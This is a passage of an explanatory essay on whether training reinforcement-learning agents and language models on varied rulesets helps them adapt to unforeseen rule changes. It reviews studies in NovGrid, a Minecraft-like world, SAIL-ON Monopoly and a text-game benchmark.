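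### Reasons to expect a varied list to help

The simplest argument is that if training includes enough variety, the real change will be just one more variant. This holds when the change is a new combination of known parts, as with the hidden rules that AdA worked out in XLand.

Training on varied rules might also help with changes that the generator cannot produce, because it rewards an agent for trying things and remembering the results, which could be useful under almost any rule. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models offers only limited support for this idea. It assumes an agent that already copes with changes to every variable, and it does not guarantee that practice with some changes will produce such an agent.

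The best evidence for this argument is the Gran Turismo policy that coped with an unknown physics update. However, that update may have resembled a change of car, and a new rule might not resemble any earlier rule.

### Reasons to doubt it

A generator can produce only the variations its designer thought of. In CoinRun, adding the coin's position to the list was easy once somebody had seen the agents run past a moved coin. Before that, a designer who hadn't thought to vary the position in training might not have thought to vary it in testing either.

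A longer list also leaves less practice with each combination of rules. If a generator treats NovGrid's 11 example changes as independent switches, each on half the time, only one episode in 2,048 has the original rules. If each is on 5% of the time, 57% of episodes have the original rules, but any given pair of changes appears without others in only about one episode in 635.

Training on more variants does not always reduce performance. The wheeled robot did almost as well when trained on four map generators instead of one. But its maps required many of the same skills, and extra variety probably reduces performance more when each new rule requires a different response.

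Another objection is that a robust agent may never notice an opportunity. In the room with two keys, the policy that always carries both will still fetch them after somebody leaves the door unlocked. Because the policy is robust, it still succeeds, so no failure prompts it to change.

### When lava becomes safe

Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, tested how three learning agents responded to a barrier, a delta and a shortcut novelty in NovGrid. Each agent first mastered an eight-by-eight grid under one set of rules. One agent used PPO, which learns only from real experience. DreamerV2 learns a neural network model of its environment and trains its policy entirely on imagined experience from that model. The paper's own agent, WorldCloner, combines a PPO policy with a list of explicit rules:

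1. During training, it records what each action does and under what conditions. For example, using the yellow key in front of the locked door unlocks it.
2. Once the rules and the policy are reliable, it stops learning and compares each result with the rules' predictions.
3. If the same rule fails twice in a row, or predictions repeatedly fail in the same state, it starts learning again. A single observation is enough to correct a rule.
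4. It retrains the policy on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined experience, using the corrected rules to generate the imagined part.

The table shows how many steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue key replaces the yellow one | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
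| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |

Imagined experience clearly helped after the first two changes. DreamerV2 needed the fewest real steps, although it updated its policy more than 200 times as often as WorldCloner. WorldCloner had some help because its rule learner received labeled facts, such as each object's color and whether a door was locked. Results varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little.

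DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the lava, even after 2.5 million further steps in several runs. Its policy trained only on its model's predictions, and the model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the agent kept avoiding it. The old route still reached the goal, so the agent never collected the experience that would have corrected the model. The other two agents found the shortcut because their behavior varied slightly, but they took more than 25,000 steps to start reacting.

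*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) reports a similar split among exploration methods, which make an agent try actions it does not currently prefer. After lava became safe, some methods led the agent to the shortcut and others never did.

None of the three agents in the 2023 study had trained on variants, so the study does not compare preparation with adaptation. It does show that an agent can keep learning and still miss an opportunity. If the agent never steps on the lava, it has no more evidence about the lava than an agent with frozen weights.

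A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that training on both kinds of lava would teach the agent to look for the shortcut only if training also rewarded it over enough episodes. The long route earned 0.972 and the shortcut 0.991, while stepping on deadly lava subtracted 1 point and ended the episode. If the two kinds look the same and only the current episode counts, the shortcut is worth trying only if the agent is more than 99% sure that the lava is safe, so a well-trained agent would usually take the long route. If the agent remembers the result and the lava stays the same, testing lava that is equally likely to be safe or deadly would make up for the expected loss after about 100 more episodes.

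### Repairing a plan that has stopped working

Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, combined planning with learning for an agent that makes a pogo stick in a grid world inspired by Minecraft. The agent starts with a handwritten description of what each action requires and achieves. It then works as follows:

1. A planning program finds a sequence of actions that should produce the pogo stick.
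2. The agent carries out the plan and checks whether each action has its expected effect.
3. If an action fails, a reinforcement learner takes over. It earns a reward for reaching any state from which the rest of the plan can work.
4. While exploring, the learner favors new objects, new actions and the action that failed.
5. The agent stores the solution and returns to the plan. It uses the same solution whenever that action fails again.

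In the hardest test, the agent could get rubber only by placing a tap next to a new kind of tree. To do so, it had to stand one square away from the tree, a condition its handwritten description could not express. The learner found the solution by trying basic movements.

Goel and colleagues compared three versions of their method, RAPid-Learn, with two agents that learned the original task and then continued training after the change. The table shows the average number of steps that one version of RAPid-Learn and the two other agents needed to adapt.

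| Change | RAPid-Learn | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, with a tap | 28,500 | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Breaking trees takes an axe, and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 | 176,000 | 808,000 |
| Breaking trees takes an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 | 98,000 | 557,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 | 167,000 | 790,000 |
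| Trees yield planks instead of logs | 6,820 | 68,600 | 193,000 |

When the comparison agents learned at all, RAPid-Learn learned at least ten times as fast. This was partly because of its handwritten knowledge, which let it relearn one step and keep the rest. The comparison agents had practised only the original task, so we can't tell from their results how agents trained on many rulesets would have done.

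An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so it cannot process a new type of object or issue a new command unless someone has reserved a place for it. Before the original training, the researchers had to add placeholders to the comparison agents' networks for the changes they planned to introduce. Anyone preparing an agent for unknown changes would have to guess how many placeholders to leave.

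RAPid-Learn also depends on what its designers expected. It responds only when an action in its plan fails, so it would keep following the old plan if a shortcut appeared. Goel and colleagues name handling beneficial changes as a goal for future work.

### Rule changes chosen by another team

In most of these experiments, the same research group designed both the changes and the agent that had to handle them. A large US research program, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), separated the two jobs. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced the program. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), it started in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023.

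Monopoly was one of its test games. One team built a simulator and wrote rule changes, and other teams built agents without seeing those changes. Agents had to respond as soon as a change appeared, with no break for retraining. Kejriwal and Thomas report that two of the three teams tested this way used methods such as planning and probabilistic reasoning instead of reinforcement learning.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that uses rents, dice probabilities and other facts to estimate the value of the position each possible move would produce, then picks the best move. When the agent observes that one of these facts has changed, it uses the new value in the calculation. The researchers chose not to train a large network in advance because they did not know what changes to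 prepare it for. They did not test that alternative.

Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simple opponents, with one change introduced partway through. Before the change, the agent won 76% of its games. The table shows its results for changes the evaluators rated easy, medium and hard, in that order.

| Type of change | Trials with correct detection | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|
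| Attributes, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| Board positions and color groups | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |
| New classes of objects or actions | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |

The agent won as often as before after the board changed, even though it correctly reported the change in only a third to a half of trials. It can evidently handle some changes without explicitly detecting them, perhaps because it reads the current board before every move. It did much worse on the hard new classes, where it won 29% of games. Four equally good players would each win 25%, so the agent had lost nearly all of its advantage. The best competing agent won 43% in that setting.

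A later agent did much better in a similar test. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports results for more than 60 hidden changes, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The changes involved new actions (such as staying in jail by choice), new interactions between players (such as lending money), and new relations between properties (such as having to build evenly across a color group). The agent detected the change in every trial in eight of nine settings and in 80% of trials in the other, with no false alarms. Its win rate relative to a standard opponent rose in four settings and fell in five, by at most about 10 percentage points.

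The paper gives an example of how the agent works out what has changed. A player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is usually $50, so the agent expects the player to have $450 left but observes $477. The mismatch shows that something has changed. The agent then tries every fine from $1 to $500 and finds that only $23 fits.

Noticing a rule change depends less on the designers than explaining it does, because any failed prediction can reveal a change, even one nobody imagined. To explain the change, the agent has to search among possibilities the designers wrote down, in this case different values of the fine. If the fine now depended on how many houses the player owned, this search would find a number that fits one payment and fails on the next. The agent could still notice that failure, an advantage over a policy that makes no predictions.

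Agent teams could partly anticipate even SAIL-ON's hidden changes. They knew the game, and people in the program had agreed on broad categories of change, so a team could prepare for a category without knowing the specific examples. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels of novelty, from objects and actions to rules, goals and events.

### The missing experiment

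No published experiment seems to train agents on many rulesets and then test them on a kind of rule change that another team chose and kept hidden. Some studies come close. XLand-MiniGrid's agents did much worse on new kinds of goals, but the kinds of rules stayed the same. The Gran Turismo update was a real surprise, but it changed the game's physics rather than its rules.

A test with robot arms also comes close. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent on 45 simulated tabletop tasks, but it failed on all five held-out tasks. The researchers then gave the agent a new objective, which was to reach hidden targets among positions already visited during exploration. In one of its three modes, the agent kept improving with experience for longer than training had required. So it could adapt to a new objective when the movements were familiar,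 but it failed on tasks that required new movements.

Results from language models are more encouraging. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained models on four types of household task in a text-based world, then tested them on two other types. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 58% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 36% of tasks that involved placing two objects. Training aimed at learning to adapt raised those rates to 81% and 50%. But cooling an object and putting it somewhere is much like heating it and putting it somewhere, which was among the training tasks, so this is better evidence about new combinations than about new kinds of rule.

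The missing experiment would be hard to design fairly, because somebody has to choose the "unforeseen" changes. If testers look for changes that break a trained agent, preparation will seem worse than it is. The study of modified Atari games chose its changes partly because they would break trained agents. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) likewise developed its changes to the shooting game Doom using a trained agent that had won 991 of 1,000 ordinary games as its point of comparison. Preparation will seem better than it is if the testers think like the people who wrote the training generator.

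Adaptive methods have the same problem. RAPid-Learn's tests included only changes that blocked the plan, the only type it can detect. A test also loses its value once researchers publish it, because anyone can then add its changes to a training list.

SAIL-ON's separation of teams is a partial solution. A stronger test would use several independent teams of testers and include both shortcuts and changes that do not matter. It would give the same hidden changes to agents trained on many rulesets and to agents that relearn, and it would have to count the reward each agent loses while it adjusts.

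### Games that defy common sense

Today's language models are trained on text about an enormous number of games, workplaces and machines. This could count as the widest training range of all, so a rule that is new to a game's designers might still be familiar to the model. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 new text games whose hidden rules are unfamiliar or contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not.

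In each game, the model receives a goal and a list of possible actions but not the rules. It plays five episodes, or ten in the five hardest games, and its weights stay fixed. Ten games are identical in every episode, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the same rules. A score of 100 equals the best known or estimated result.

The table shows selected results. For the models, the best score is the highest score in each series of episodes, averaged over three series. The gain compares the last few episodes with the first few. OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a model use files and tools while it plays.

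| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 with a full record of earlier episodes | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
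| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

Comparing Claude Opus 5 with and without a record of earlier episodes is the fairest way to see what experience adds. The record raised its average score from 36.6 to 48.2 and turned a slight decline into a clear gain. Without the record, the model could use only its general knowledge and what it observed during the current episode.

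Li and colleagues emphasize that the best people beat every model. However, the top human score takes the best of 21 to 30 players separately for each game, while the models' scores are averages over three attempts. The average person did worse than ten of the eleven models that played with OpenCode. The people were college students who earned a bonus for the highest scores.

The models sometimes drew the wrong conclusions from experience. In a game about combining gems, one failed combination led Claude Opus 5 to conclude that it should never combine gems of that level. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points when 791 were possible. In another run of the game, a method that rewrites the model's instructions after each episode responded to one failure by banning many untested combinations, including one that would have worked. Like the agent that never tried the lava, the model had stopped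 collecting evidence that could have corrected it.

Some models also improved more slowly when the surface of a game changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when every episode was identical, but by only 2.2 when the characters or layouts changed. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 4.1 and 3.5. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving whatever was first on the menu, even after the menu changed and the king had rejected dishes in that position.

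The hidden rules stay the same throughout each series, so the benchmark does not test whether a model detects a change in a rule it has already learned in play. But the counterintuitive games pose a similar problem by contradicting what the model learned in earlier training. A model that learned to associate hard work with promotion has to stop relying on that association, much as the agent in the room has to stop relying on the yellow key.

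Broad pretraining probably didn't cover most of these variants as game rules, because the designers tried to invent rules that no existing game uses. But it did cover the concepts behind them, such as lunches, theft and promotions, so the models could produce the right hypothesis once the evidence suggested it. In this sense, pretraining is like a generator with an extremely rich set of parts. A language model can readily produce the hypothesis that a command works only when given twice, a rule that no XLand-MiniGrid ruleset can express.

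Besides being able to express a rule, a player must suspect that it might hold, test it, and drop it if the results contradict it. The gains with memory suggest that pretraining helped mainly by making this process faster. But pretraining gives designers much less control than a list of variants does. They can check whether a generator ever makes the blue key open the door, but nobody can easily check which rules a language model has learned, or which it will keep applying when they stop being true.
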